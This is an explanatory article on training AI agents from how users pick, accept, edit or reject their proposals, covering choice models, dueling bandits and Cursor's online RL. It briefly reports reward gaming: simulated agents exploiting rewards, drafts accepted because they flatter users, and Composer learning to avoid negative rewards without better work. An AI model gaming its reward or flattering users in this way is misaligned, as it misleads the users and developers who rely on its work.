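# Training an AI agent on the options people choose and the corrections they make

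## How people's responses to an agent's proposals become training data

An AI agent can learn from how people respond to its proposals. When the agent proposes actions, the person using it may pick one, accept or reject a proposal, edit it, or take over. A training program converts the response into a number, called the reward, and training changes the agent so that its later proposals earn more reward. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving rewards for them, without being given the correct answers. The reward here comes from people doing their own work, whereas textbook examples usually take it from a game score or a simulator.

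An agent built on a language model might draft replies to a user's e-mail. When a colleague asks the user to move Thursday's meeting, the agent offers three drafts: one agrees, one suggests Friday at ten, and one asks the reason for the change. Each draft is a proposal, meaning work that the agent shows a person before it is final, and the three together form a menu. If the user clicks the Friday draft, the agent records the colleague's message, all three drafts and the pick. The pick ranks the Friday draft above the other two, but it doesn't show by how much or whether the user thought any of them was good. Turning picks into numbers therefore requires a model of how likely people are to choose each option.

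When the agent offers a single draft, the record is smaller, containing only the message, the draft, and whether the user accepted it. A rejection shows that the draft was unacceptable, but not what the user would have accepted. If the user changes "Friday at ten" to "Friday at two" and sends the result, the agent has two versions of the same reply, and the difference between them shows what was wrong. If the user ignores the draft and writes their own reply, the agent stores both texts, which may have few words in common. The draft may have been wrong, or the user may have wanted to answer this colleague in their own words.

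The edit and the fresh reply are both corrections, which are responses that change or replace what the agent proposed. Users can also correct the agent in the middle of a task. For example, the assistant might be messaging the colleague on its own to settle on a time when the user takes over the thread. This kind of correction is an intervention, and a designer may score it as −1.

### Policy, reward and regret

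The assistant's policy is the rule it uses to pick drafts. Researchers write it as π(a | s), the probability of proposing action a in situation s. Here a is a draft, and s is the colleague's message plus anything else the assistant can see, such as the calendar.

The reward r is the number that a designer assigns to the user's response. The simplest scheme gives 1 when the user sends the draft unchanged and 0 otherwise. An edit could instead count as 0.5, or in proportion to how much of the draft survives, and each choice would train a somewhat different assistant. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, makes the general point that reward functions at present come from people.

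The average reward over n e-mails is (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n. If the user accepts 62 drafts out of 100, the average is 0.62. It estimates the current policy's expected reward on e-mails of this kind, and developers usually track it during training.

How does a response change the policy? Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the main family of algorithms for language models to a single form:

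Δθ ∝ Ψ ∇ log π(a | s)

θ represents the neural network's weights, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to shift them to make draft a more likely in situation s. Ψ is the draft's score, which makes the draft more likely if positive and less likely if negative. Designers often set Ψ to the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward, because this makes the updates less noisy without changing their expected direction. With an average reward of 0.62, an accepted draft scores 0.38 and a rejected one −0.62.

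Regret measures how much worse a proposal is for the user than the best one available. Let u(s, a) be the utility of a draft, meaning how good the outcome is for the user, and let b be the best reply that the assistant could have proposed. The regret of proposing a is u(s, b) − u(s, a), and the total regret is the sum over all e-mails. If the best reply would have saved the user six minutes and the assistant's draft saved four, the regret is two minutes, even if the user accepted the draft gladly and the reward was 1. The log does not contain u and the agent never observes it, so researchers can compute regret exactly only where they know the utility themselves, typically with a simulated user. Elsewhere they estimate it, or prove limits on it from assumptions about how people respond.

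The version of the assistant that wrote the drafts also matters. Data are on-policy when the current policy π produced the actions, and off-policy when an earlier policy π′ did. If the developer updates the assistant overnight, Monday's responses become off-policy on Tuesday, because they describe the user's reaction to drafts that the new version may no longer write. One remedy is to weight each record by π(a | s)/π′(a | s), so that a draft the new version writes twice as often counts double. Weighting can't correct for drafts that the old version never wrote, because the log contains no responses to them.

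Almost everyone trains on slightly stale data. Lambert explains that the theory behind these updates assumes every action comes from the current policy, but following that strictly slows training considerably. Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm, therefore compares an action's probability under the current policy with its probability under the policy that chose it. Once the ratio of the two leaves a narrow band around 1, the algorithm ignores further pushes in the same direction. Other algorithms, called off-policy, accept old data by design. Li (2024), in *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems*, classes Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward each action leads to, as off-policy and its close relative SARSA as on-policy. Data will probably be staler for an assistant that has to wait for people to open their mail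 than for one that a program scores in seconds.

### One reply or a whole exchange

If the assistant answers separate e-mails from separate people, it faces a contextual bandit problem. In each situation the agent acts and receives a reward, and the next situation doesn't depend on what it did. (A one-armed bandit is a slot machine, and the context is what the player sees before choosing a machine.) The agent only needs to learn which draft earns the highest reward in each situation.

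Settling on a meeting time over several messages is a different kind of problem because the assistant's first message affects what the colleague writes back, which affects what the assistant can sensibly propose next. The standard model for such a task is the Markov decision process, which Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, write as the tuple (S, A, T, γ, D, R). S is the set of situations, or states, and A is the set of actions. T gives the probability of each next state given the present state and action, D describes where tasks start, and R is the reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything relevant from the thread so far.

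The remaining symbol, γ, is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. From step t onwards the agent tries to maximise the discounted return:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose the user approves the arrangement only after the third message, giving a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The return from the first message is then 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. The approval doesn't show which of the three messages deserves the credit, and much of reinforcement learning consists of methods for working that out. A bandit problem doesn't have this difficulty because there is only one action to credit.

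The designer partly decides where one step ends and the next begins. A language model writes a reply token by token (a token is a word or part of one), and each token could count as an action. According to Lambert, training from human feedback usually gives the whole reply a single reward and sets the discount factor γ to 1, since discounting the tokens would serve no purpose. He adds that discounting may matter for agents that browse the web or run code, because their successive actions are separate decisions with long-term consequences.

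### Three neighbouring kinds of training

A developer could also train an assistant by imitation, using the user's sent emails as examples of what to write, without proposals or rewards. A demonstration carries more information than a yes or no, but someone has to be able to give it. Knox and Stone point out that some tasks, such as flying a helicopter in simulation, take an expert to perform, while many more people can judge the result. They also assume, on intuition, that judging takes less mental effort than doing. When a user corrects a draft by rewriting it, the agent gets both a judgment of its own proposal and a demonstration of a better one.

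Scores on finished work come later in the process, so they don't affect the work itself. A manager might grade last week's replies out of ten, or a program might run the tests on a piece of code and report how many pass. A user's response to a proposal, by contrast, both trains the assistant and decides what the colleague receives. This gives the user a reason to respond with some care, though their aim is to get the mail answered and the training signal is a by-product.

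Developers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn language models into chatbots such as ChatGPT. Paid raters see two or more outputs for the same prompt and mark which they prefer. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, on these comparisons to give higher scores to outputs that raters tend to prefer. The language model then writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the developer uses the scores to update the language model. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which Lambert describes as part of the standard loop, keeps the text from degenerating. The language model therefore trains on predictions of human judgment, at a scale that no group of raters could match.

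With RLHF, the e-mail assistant would learn from a rater who compares two replies to an e-mail that someone else received about a meeting. The user knows the calendar and the colleague, and has to deal with the consequences of the reply. But the user may be in a hurry, while the rater has instructions and is paid to read to the end. The boundary between RLHF and learning from users is not sharp, because a company can train a reward model on its users' choices and edits and leave the rest of the RLHF process unchanged.

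### Early experiments with rewards given by hand

People were rewarding and punishing learning programs by hand well before there were chatbots. In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) asked 18 people to teach a simulated cook called Sophie to mix a batter and put it in the oven. The players could not tell Sophie what to do, but they could use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment. A standard Q-learning algorithm (γ = 0.75) treated each reward as feedback on what had just happened. All but one player succeeded, according to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, but they did not use rewards the way the algorithm was designed to interpret them. Players could attach a reward to a particular object, and 15 of the 18 at some point rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint about what to pick up next. Most players also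 gave more praise than blame, even in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie still performed poorly. The study was small and used a toy task, but it exposed a general problem, which is that an algorithm can interpret a signal differently from how the person meant it. Thomaz and Breazeal responded by giving players a separate channel for guidance.

Knox and Stone's TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) agent learns to predict the reinforcement its trainer would give for each action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. The method assumes that an attentive trainer has already considered where an action leads, so the agent predicts only one step at a time and does not add up future rewards. When the trainer gives no signal, the agent learns nothing, because the trainer may have stopped watching. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*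 (2009), Knox and Stone had nine people train Tetris agents with two keys, one for good and one for bad. On each trainer's third attempt, after two for practice, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average by their third game, whereas one of the self-taught programs in the comparison needed 120 games to reach 50. Programs that learned alone eventually did far better, some clearing hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. *Deep TAMER* (2017) extended the method to more complex inputs, and after 15 minutes of training, all nine of its agents matched or beat their own trainers at a bowling video game.

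### What the agent is trained on and what the person wants

In the Tetris experiment, the agents chose whatever they predicted would please the trainer, but Knox and Stone judged them by lines cleared, a number that the agents ignored and that the trainers had been told to raise. Anyone could therefore check whether pleasing the trainer and playing well went together. An e-mail assistant has no comparable measure. A user might skim a draft that agrees to a new meeting time, send it, and find out an hour later that it clashes with a dentist's appointment. The agent would then get a reward of 1 for a draft that was worse than no reply. Users may also accept a draft because it flatters them. Conversely, they sometimes reject a good draft because they want to write something warmer.

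Training raises the expected reward, while the user wants the expected utility to rise. For a single reply, the same policy is best for both if expected reward ranks the drafts in the same order as utility, so that r(s, a) > r(s, b) exactly when u(s, a) > u(s, b). Knox and Stone give a similar condition for the agent's predictions, which need only rank the actions in the same order as the trainer's reinforcement would. A developer can test their condition against the trainer's next responses, but can't test the one for reward and utility this way, because the log holds only responses. Whether reward and utility agree may also change over time, since trainers probably expect more as the agent improves, though Knox and Stone had not tested this conjecture.

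Rewards that programmers write in advance can also miss their purpose. Taylor mentions a simulated bicycle that rode in circles and a boat that got stuck collecting rewards instead of completing its task. An onlooker could see that the agent was doing badly despite its high reward. With the e-mail assistant, the person who would naturally notice such a problem is the user, whose approval is also the reward.

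## Choosing one option from several

A pick of the Friday draft from the menu of three is uncertain evidence of what the user prefers, because people misclick, skim and change their minds. Researchers usually describe such picks with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed for pairs in 1952 and the psychologist Duncan Luce generalised to longer menus in 1959. The probability of picking option i is

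P(i) = exp(βuᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βuⱼ)

where uᵢ is the utility of option i and the sum runs over every option on the menu.

The number β sets how reliably the user picks the better option. If three drafts have utilities 2, 1 and 0, a user with β = 1 picks them with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With β = 3 the user picks the best draft 95% of the time, and with β = 0 the user picks at random. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula by assuming that a person settles for a good enough option. Of all the patterns of choice that fall short of the best by a given amount on average, the formula gives the most random one, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. Picks alone can't separate β from the scale of the utilities, since doubling one and halving the other leaves every probability unchanged. A careless user with strong preferences can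 therefore have the same pick probabilities as a careful user with mild ones.

To learn from a pick, the agent uses the formula to infer the user's utilities from the choice. It may be unsure whether this user prefers to suggest Friday (utilities of 2 for Friday, 1 for agreeing and 0 for asking why) or prefers to agree (1, 2 and 0). A user who prefers Friday would pick the Friday draft with probability 0.67, and a user who prefers to agree would pick it with probability 0.24. If the agent initially considers the two preferences equally likely, Bayes' rule gives a 0.73 probability that the user prefers Friday after one Friday pick, and 0.88 after a second on a similar e-mail.

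An agent built on a neural network can't list every possible set of utilities, so it adjusts its estimates in small steps. When a person picks option i, the agent raises its estimate of uᵢ by ηβ(1 − P(i)) and lowers its estimate for each rejected option j by ηβP(j), where η is the step size. If all three estimates start at 0, β is 1 and η is 0.3, picking Friday raises its estimate to 0.2 and lowers the other two to −0.1. Unexpected picks change the estimates more. If three drafts have estimates of 2, 1 and 0, with the same β and η, picking the highest-rated draft raises its estimate by 0.10, while picking the lowest-rated draft raises its estimate by 0.27.

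### Forced picks and "none of these"

Utilities of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0 (0.67, 0.24 and 0.09), because adding 10 to each utility multiplies every exponential by exp(10), which cancels. Utilities of −8, −9 and −10 also give these probabilities, even though the user wouldn't want to send any of the three drafts. A forced pick therefore ranks the options but can't show whether any of them is good, and collecting more picks doesn't change this. The step-by-step update has the same limitation, because its increases and decreases add up to zero, which leaves the average estimate where it started.

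Adding a "none of these" button fixes the zero point. Let its utility be 0, meaning that the user is as well off writing the reply unaided. With drafts worth 2, 1 and 0, the user clicks the button about 8% of the time. With drafts worth −1, −2 and −3, the figure is 64%, and with drafts worth 12, 11 and 10 it is about one click in 245,000. The agent can then recover the level of each draft and not just the order:

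uᵢ = (1/β) · log(P(i) / P(none))

If the user picks Friday 61% of the time and "none of these" 8.3% of the time, the Friday draft is worth about 2 when β is 1. The estimate gets weak at the top of the scale, since an agent that has never seen a click on the button can't tell 9 from 12. It also depends on people using the button as intended. Some users will close the window instead, and a log that keeps only completed picks leaves them out. (With one draft and the button, the menu becomes the accept-or-reject case, where 0 is the acceptance threshold.)

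The reward has the same gap. If every pick earns +1 and the user has to pick, the average reward is always 1, regardless of the quality of the drafts. Subtracting that average as a baseline gives every menu a score of 0, so training doesn't change how the agent composes menus. Without the baseline, the updates are noise that averages to zero.

Scoring the chosen draft relative to the rejected ones works better. For a menu of three, the designer could give the chosen draft +2/3 and each rejected draft −1/3, the same values the step-by-step update gives when the agent initially favors none of the drafts. The agent then learns to write drafts that users choose over its other drafts. The scores on each menu sum to zero, so their average can't show whether the agent is improving. The comparison also can't reveal flattery if all three drafts flatter the user.

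With the "none of these" button, a designer can score a pick as 1 and a press of the button as 0. The average reward is then 0.92 for the drafts worth 2, 1 and 0, and 0.36 for those worth −1, −2 and −3. The average also depends on how many drafts the menu has. According to the choice model, people pick a single draft worth 0 half the time, but they pick one of five such drafts 83% of the time. A designer who lengthens the menu could mistake the higher average for better writing.

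### Composing the menu

The agent picks the options the user chooses from, which limits what it can learn from the choice. It learns little from a choice between two drafts that say "Friday at ten" and "Friday at 10 a.m.", because the user has little reason to prefer either. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, measure the difficulty of a comparison by how far the probability of a win is from one half. The number of picks needed to tell two options apart grows with the inverse square of that distance. At β = 1, a utility difference of 1 gives a win probability of 0.73 and a difference of 0.1 gives 0.525, so the smaller difference takes about 85 times as many picks to detect, and the user would gain almost nothing from the answer.

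Near-duplicate options also make the choice model's predictions less accurate, which economists call the red bus/blue bus problem. Suppose a user is equally happy to agree or to suggest Friday, and picks each half the time. If the agent adds a second Friday draft, the formula predicts that the user will pick each of the three drafts a third of the time. In practice, the user will probably still agree half the time and split the rest between the two Friday drafts. An agent that uses the formula to learn from those choices would value agreeing 0.69 higher than suggesting Friday, even though the user likes them equally.

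A menu is most useful when the agent's rival ideas about the user predict different picks. A menu of one sensible draft and two absurd ones is varied, but the agent can predict the pick, so it learns little from it. Jeon and colleagues measured usefulness by expected information gain, which is how much an answer should narrow the agent's beliefs, averaged over the answers it thinks likely. They used this measure to decide what kind of feedback to request, but it can also rank menus. In their tests, demonstrations were the most informative when the agent knew little, and comparisons became more informative later, for fine adjustments.

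An agent gets no direct feedback on options it doesn't show. A neural network can estimate how much the user would like an option from their picks among similar drafts, but if the assistant has never offered to phone the colleague instead, it can't learn from those picks that the user would have liked that. So the agent has to try drafts that it doesn't yet rate highly. A menu lets it do this with little inconvenience to the user, since two places can hold the best drafts so far and the third can hold an experiment that the user can ignore.

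### Dueling bandits

In *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue and Joachims (2009) formalized this problem so that a search engine could learn from its users which of many ranking rules works best. Users' behaviour can show which of two sets of results they prefer, but gives no reliable score for either. In a dueling bandits problem, the agent therefore shows two options at each step and sees only which one wins. The probability that option w beats option w′ is ½ + ε(w, w′), where ε depends on the difference between their utilities. The choice formula for pairs is one case the theory covers.

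Total regret after T comparisons is

Δ_T = Σₜ [ε(w\*, wₜ) + ε(w\*, w′ₜ)]

where w\* is the best option and wₜ and w′ₜ are the two on show at step t. If 70% of users would prefer the best option to wₜ, then wₜ adds 0.2. This regret counts lost preferences, not lost utility.

Yue and Joachims' algorithm keeps one current rule, which is a list of weights. At each step it nudges the weights in a random direction and compares the result with the current rule. If the nudged version wins, the current rule moves a little in that direction, and otherwise it stays put. They proved that the expected regret is at most

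2λ_T · T^(3/4) · √(26RdL)

Here d is the number of weights, R is the radius of the space of rules, L limits how sharply preferences change between neighbouring rules, and λ_T approaches 1 as T grows. Total regret keeps rising, but the limit on regret per comparison falls in proportion to T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. The proof assumes that utility has a single peak, so the rule can't get stuck at a lesser one. In simulations, the algorithm did about as well as one given the exact probability of each win, even though it learned from only a single noisy pick per step.

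Learning is faster when the agent chooses from a fixed list of K options. In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues give an algorithm that compares one candidate with all the others in turn, drops each option that clearly loses, and replaces the candidate when another option clearly beats it. Its expected regret after T comparisons is on the order of (K/ε₁₂) · log T, where ε₁₂ is the margin by which the best option beats the second best. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore only doubles this bound. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor.

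The proof for K options assumes that people's preferences put all the options in a single ranking, and that an option's winning margin grows with its lead in that ranking. Real preferences may instead run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe later algorithms that require only that one option beats every other in a direct comparison. One of these algorithms has regret of the order of K² + K log T. Most of this work also assumes that preferences stay fixed. *A Relative Exponential Weighing Algorithm for Adversarial Utility-based Dueling Bandits* (2016) proves that if preferences can shift arbitrarily, the regret of any algorithm can grow at least as fast as √(KT).

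Under Yue and Joachims' measure, regret reaches zero only when the agent shows the best option twice, but a menu of two identical drafts is useless to the person reading it. Yue and colleagues therefore define a second measure, weak regret, which counts only the better of the two options. It suits the e-mail assistant, whose user can send the good draft and ignore the other. Chen and Frazier (2017), in *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, give an algorithm called Winner Stays whose expected weak regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. Once the best option is always on the menu, the agent can try other options beside it without adding weak regret. For menus of more than two, Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Dueling Bandits*, prove a regret limit of order log T that tightens as the menu grows. None of these measures counts the time it takes to read a longer menu.

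### Position bias

People tend to favour the option listed first. Yue and Joachims note that search users tend to click on higher results regardless of relevance, so a click depends on both the result and its place on the page. The choice model can account for this with a bonus b for first place, which gives the option there a weight of exp(βu + b). With three equally good drafts and b = 0.5, the user picks the top one 45% of the time and each of the others 27% of the time.

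An agent that ignores the bonus will overrate the top draft. If it also puts its favourite on top, people will keep choosing that draft and the agent will keep overrating it. Search engines deal with this by interleaving: they mix the results of two ranking rules into one list and credit each click to the rule that supplied the result. Yue and Joachims use this method for their comparisons. An e-mail assistant could shuffle its drafts instead. Shuffling doesn't correct any single pick, but over many menus each draft appears on top equally often, and if the agent records the order, it can estimate the bonus b and allow for it. Users may be annoyed that the best draft keeps moving.

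### How menus and suggestions change decisions

So far the user's preferences have been fixed and the agent has only had to find them. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) tested how an agent's suggestions affect people who are still learning what they want. Each of 52 people played alone and with each of four agents, making 30 pulls a game on six slot machines with different average payouts. When playing with an agent, they named the machine they wanted, saw the agent's suggestion, and then pulled any machine they liked.

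Players switched to the agent's suggestion in only about 4% of decisions, or roughly once a game, but their later choices shifted. The most influential agent explored widely at first and less as the game neared its end. People playing with this agent took fewer than 2 pulls on average to reach a machine it would have suggested, compared with 5.4 for people playing alone.

Regret is the number of points lost compared with always pulling the best machine. People alone had a regret of 23 and this agent alone had 22, while the two together did better than either. A second agent used the same method with a fixed rate of exploration. Its regret alone was almost the same (23), but its teams did 6 points worse on average. The 21 players who explored first and then settled cut their regret to 16 with the better agent. However, the researchers sorted players into groups by hand after seeing how they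 played. The game was also short, and the bonus was at most a dollar.

The choice model treats each pick as new evidence about stable utilities, but in this game the players' own first choices were already moving towards what the agent had suggested earlier. A log of accepted suggestions would have shown almost no influence. An agent trained on the players' first choices would be learning partly from its own advice. The advice was often good, so the players may well have been right to move, but the log couldn't show that.

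Restricting the options people can choose from has a more direct effect. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,600 people to play 16,000 games of fighting a wildfire on a ten-by-ten grid. At each step the player put out one burning tile, and the fire then spread at random. A trained AI agent scored every burning tile from 0 to 1, and the player could choose only tiles whose scores, after a small random boost, came within a set margin of the best one. The player's options ranged from almost no choice at a margin of 0 to every burning tile at a margin of 1.

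The best margin was about 0.1. Players' reward fell with each tile that caught fire. With this margin, their average reward was 29.65% better than that of people playing alone and 2.31% better than that of the AI agent alone, which itself easily beat unaided people. The system found good margins with a bandit algorithm, which concentrated its trials on the range that gave the best rewards. The game was simplified, and Straitouri and colleagues question whether the result generalises. They also used the same margin in every situation, and varying it might work better.

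The AI agent in this study didn't learn from the players' picks. If it had, the narrow menu would have preserved the agent's mistakes by hiding every tile the agent wrongly scored low. The menu that helps a person most today can therefore be a bad one to learn from, so a learning agent would have to include some low-scoring options occasionally.

Withholding a suggestion sometimes helps people decide. Harvard's engineering school reports two experiments by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, in which 316 and 964 participants chose exercise programmes for fictitious patients. A reinforcement learning agent decided whether to show a recommendation, give a partial explanation or withhold the answer. In both experiments, people working with an agent trained for accuracy made more accurate decisions than people who always saw a recommendation with an explanation.

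### Other feedback as a choice from a set

Jeon and colleagues argue that many responses besides picking from a menu are also choices, an idea they call reward-rational implicit choice. To use it, a designer specifies what the person could have done and what each option means for the agent's behaviour. The choice formula then applies as before.

Switching off a robot is an example, because the person could have pressed the button or done nothing. Pressing it stands for the robot staying where it is, and doing nothing stands for the robot carrying on, so a press is evidence that stopping was better than continuing. Praise and blame fit the scheme less obviously. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward a robot relative to what they expected of it, so they interpret a punishment as a preference for the expected behaviour over the actual one. The scheme also explains why the instruction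 "do not go into the water" doesn't mean "stand still", since a person who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so.

Because the same formula models all these responses, the agent can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. The kind of response a user chooses is also informative. A user who discards a draft could have edited it instead, so discarding it suggests that the draft was beyond repair.

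To learn from a person's choice, the agent needs to know which options they considered. Jeon and colleagues warn that an agent may guess these options wrongly when it can't see them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines the effects of such errors. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapper makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts concludes that they like flashy wrappers, high prices and fewer peanuts.

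The experiment used simulated people who demonstrated routes across grids containing lava. The simulated person picked the best route from one set, and the robot interpreted the pick as if it came from another. Regret was the reward the robot lost through this error, compared with a robot that knew the true set. The median regret was 0 in every category of error, so a wrong guess about the set often did no harm. The average regret was also close to 0 when both sets contained the best route. When only the robot's set contained it, the average rose to 0.228 if the robot's set included all of the person's options, and to 2.059 if it left some out, with a worst case of 24.7. In the worst cases, the person's pick was the poorest route in the robot's assumed set, and the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted.

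Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should lean towards assuming that the person chose from a large set of options. A large set is more likely to contain options worse than the person's pick, which keeps the robot from learning the exact reverse of what the person wants. But this protection requires the person to have considered at least two options. The shopper considered only one, and in that case assuming a larger set causes the mistake.

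The e-mail assistant can have the same problem even though it wrote the options itself. Suppose the user is on a phone, sees only the top draft and sends it. That draft is worth 0, while the second and third, below the edge of the screen, are worth 2 and 1. If the agent assumes that the user read all three, it will raise the odds that the top draft is worth 2 and the second 0, rather than the reverse, by a factor of about seven. If it knew that the user had seen only the top draft, it would learn nothing from the pick, because the formula gives a lone option a probability of 1 whatever its utility. An interface can reduce the error by recording which drafts appeared on the screen, though the user may not read all of those.

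## Accepting or rejecting a single suggestion

An assistant that completes text while the user types usually shows one suggestion at a time, in grey after the cursor. The user presses Tab to accept it, or keeps typing. The user hasn't asked for the suggestion, so the agent has to decide whether to show one. Companies have described training on these choices in most detail for code editors, where a designer has to set a reward for an accepted suggestion, for a rejected one and for showing nothing.

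### The acceptance threshold

Let the reward be a for an acceptance, −b for a rejection and 0 for silence. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward from making the suggestion is

pa − (1 − p)b

Suggesting beats silence when this is above 0, or when p(a + b) > b. The agent therefore gains by making a suggestion exactly when

p > b/(a + b)

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives an example for Tab, the completion model in the code editor Cursor. With a = 0.75 and b = 0.25, the threshold is 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, so the agent should show it. At a 10% chance, the expected reward is −0.15, so the agent should show nothing.

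A heavier penalty leads the agent to make fewer suggestions. If a stays at 0.75, raising b to 0.75 moves the threshold to 50%, and raising it to 2.25 moves it to 75%. With no penalty, the threshold is 0 and the agent never has a reason to withhold a suggestion. Only the ratio of a to b matters, and it reflects an assumption about how much the user gains from an accepted suggestion and loses from a rejected one. For example, 25% is the right threshold if an accepted suggestion saves three seconds and a rejected one wastes one.

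The reward influences what the agent suggests as well as when it makes a suggestion. A closing bracket with a 90% chance of acceptance earns 0.65 on average, while a ten-line function with a 50% chance earns only 0.25, even though the function may save far more work. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated than this example and takes the size of a suggestion into account. GitHub originally tuned its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, but according to the company's *The road to better completions*, this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that users accept and keep.

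A developer can also filter the model's suggestions without changing the model. Jain cites a 2022 analysis of Copilot by Parth Thakkar, who found a small statistical model that computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and the user's last response. Copilot showed nothing when the score fell below 15%. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) explains that JetBrains, which makes code editors, has to switch off its existing filters to collect unbiased data for new ones, because filters hide some suggestions from users. Users notice when the filters are off, so the company collects less of this data than it would like.

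### Learning the threshold with a policy gradient

Cursor instead trains the Tab model itself to avoid bad suggestions. The model acts partly at random, so that in similar situations it sometimes makes a suggestion and sometimes doesn't. Training uses the update from the first section, with the reward itself as the score. According to the policy gradient theorem, this update on average moves the weights in the direction that raises the average reward J fastest. With x for the action (a now stands for a reward),

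∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(x | s) · R(s, x)]

R is the reward for one action, and E is an average over the situations that arise and the actions the current model takes in them.

Suppose the model chooses between showing one suggestion, with probability q, and staying silent. Silence earns 0, so it contributes nothing to the average. With Cursor's example rewards, the average push towards showing the suggestion is q(1 − q)(p − 0.25), where p is the probability that users accept it. The push is positive if users accept more than a quarter of the time and negative below that. Training doesn't require an estimate of p, because acceptances and rejections push in opposite directions and balance at the threshold. The factor q also means that learning nearly stops in situations where the model has become almost silent, so if users would now welcome suggestions there, the model will be slow to learn this.

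The formula averages over the current model's actions, so older records can move the update in the wrong direction. For example, if users accept suggestion A 45% of the time and suggestion B 65% of the time, the average rewards might be 0.2 and 0.4. Suppose the old model showed A in 90 of 100 cases, and the current model shows each half the time. In the old records, A earned a total of 18 and B earned 4, so an update on them would favour A, the worse suggestion. In 100 new records from the current model, A would earn 10 and B 20, so the update would favour B. The reweighting described earlier restores these totals, but the estimate is noisier because 10 records of B have to represent 50.

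Cursor addresses this by releasing each new version to users quickly. When Jain described the system in September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The Tab model was handling over 400 million requests a day, so even a short window produced a lot of data.

### What Cursor Tab gained

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes and users typed about as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), though Cursor doesn't report this figure itself. Cursor also didn't publish the underlying acceptance rate, but if it was 30%, users would have accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model and rejected 70. The new model would make 79 suggestions instead, of which users would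 accept about 30 and reject 49. On these numbers, most of the gain came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected.

That is a real benefit if rejected suggestions distract people, but other methods produce a similar pattern. GitHub also trains the model behind Copilot's next edit suggestions with reinforcement learning, but the reward comes from a large language model that grades the suggestions, not from live users. After the model's May update, developers saw 18.8% fewer suggestions and accepted them at a 23.2% higher rate. In November, the figures were 24.5% and 26.5%. By these figures, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before after the May update, and about 4% fewer after the November one. JetBrains' filter raised acceptance rates by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language, while the share of code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%.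 Those falls were not statistically significant, with only 62 to 151 users in each group.

Cursor compared its new model with the previous one, not with the previous one plus a well-chosen filter, so its figures can't show how much of the improvement required reinforcement learning. The figures are also Cursor's own, and no outside group has replicated them.

### From completions to coding agents

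In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions before release. A cycle takes about five hours, so the data stays almost entirely on-policy. The reward is still noisy, and training needs large batches to make progress.

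A user's response to an agent's work is less clear-cut than pressing Tab. Cursor tracks whether the agent's edits stay in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message. In a randomised comparison on Composer 1.5, edits persisted 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Responses also came 10.3% faster, which alone could have pleased users. These are also unreplicated company figures, and the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The post describes two ways Composer learned to avoid negative rewards without doing better work.

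Live responses supplement Composer's main training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning on coding tasks in simulated sessions, where the model can attempt the same problem several times. Jackson and colleagues find live training appealing because the user is much harder to simulate than the computer.

Other work from 2026 extends the idea to conversation. According to The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*, OpenClaw-RL, a system from Princeton researchers, uses a second model to classify each action as good, bad or neutral from what happens next. For example, a user who repeats a question is probably dissatisfied with the first answer. The system trains while people use it. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) found that feedback from users' behaviour improved an agent's recommendations,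 while their spoken directions made it better at handling concerns and changed preferences. Training on both worked better than asking the agent to reflect on its mistakes without training.

### How much a suggestion costs the user

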